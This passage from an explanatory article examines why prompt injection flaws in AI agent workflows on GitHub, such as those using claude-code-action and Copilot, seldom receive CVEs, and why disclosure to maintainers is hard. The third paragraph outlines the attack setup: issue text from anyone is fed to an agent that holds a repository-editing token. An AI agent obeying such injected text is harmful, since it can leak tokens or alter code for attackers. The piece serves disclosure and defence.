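The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or listed its flaw in the public CVE catalogue. Users of older versions might therefore never learn they were exposed, and an ordinary vulnerability scanner would have no entry to check.

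### Why these flaws rarely get a CVE

A CVE entry usually names a product and the versions that contain a flaw. This format suits a mistake in an action's code, such as Anthropic's handling of `.mcp.json`, which users can fix by updating the action.

Many prompt injection flaws come from the way maintainers combine components. A workflow might let anyone start an agent, put an issue's text in its prompt, and give it a token that can edit the repository. The action and the token may both work as documented, and another project may use the same version of the action safely. Then there is no faulty version to list, and updating the action won't fix the workflow.

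A CVE can instead apply to the project that combined the components. Wang and colleagues list CVEs for workflows that used `claude-code-action` in nnU-Net, which analyses medical images, and XTuner, a toolkit for training language models. Six other projects had CVEs pending, and three apparently used GitHub's template for summarising issues. One mistake in the template could therefore produce several CVEs, while many other projects that copied it get none. These entries document the flaws but are little help to someone scanning installed software, because a project's triage workflow is not part of the program people install.

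Comment and Control included both kinds of problem. Anthropic had changed its review action, so it could have published an advisory telling users to update. GitHub considered the Copilot problem part of the design, so it had no corrected version to announce. The Next Web acknowledges that prompt injection fits poorly into the existing system and that the available remedies are partial, but argues that vendors should disclose such flaws anyway, because a stolen token can do the same damage however the attacker obtained it.

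Reporting each vulnerable workflow to its maintainers is also difficult, because many projects have no private reporting channel. This was true for 102 of the cases that Wang and colleagues prioritised. Describing the flaw in a public issue would have alerted potential attackers, so the researchers withheld the details. By the time they wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed 21 of the reported workflows.
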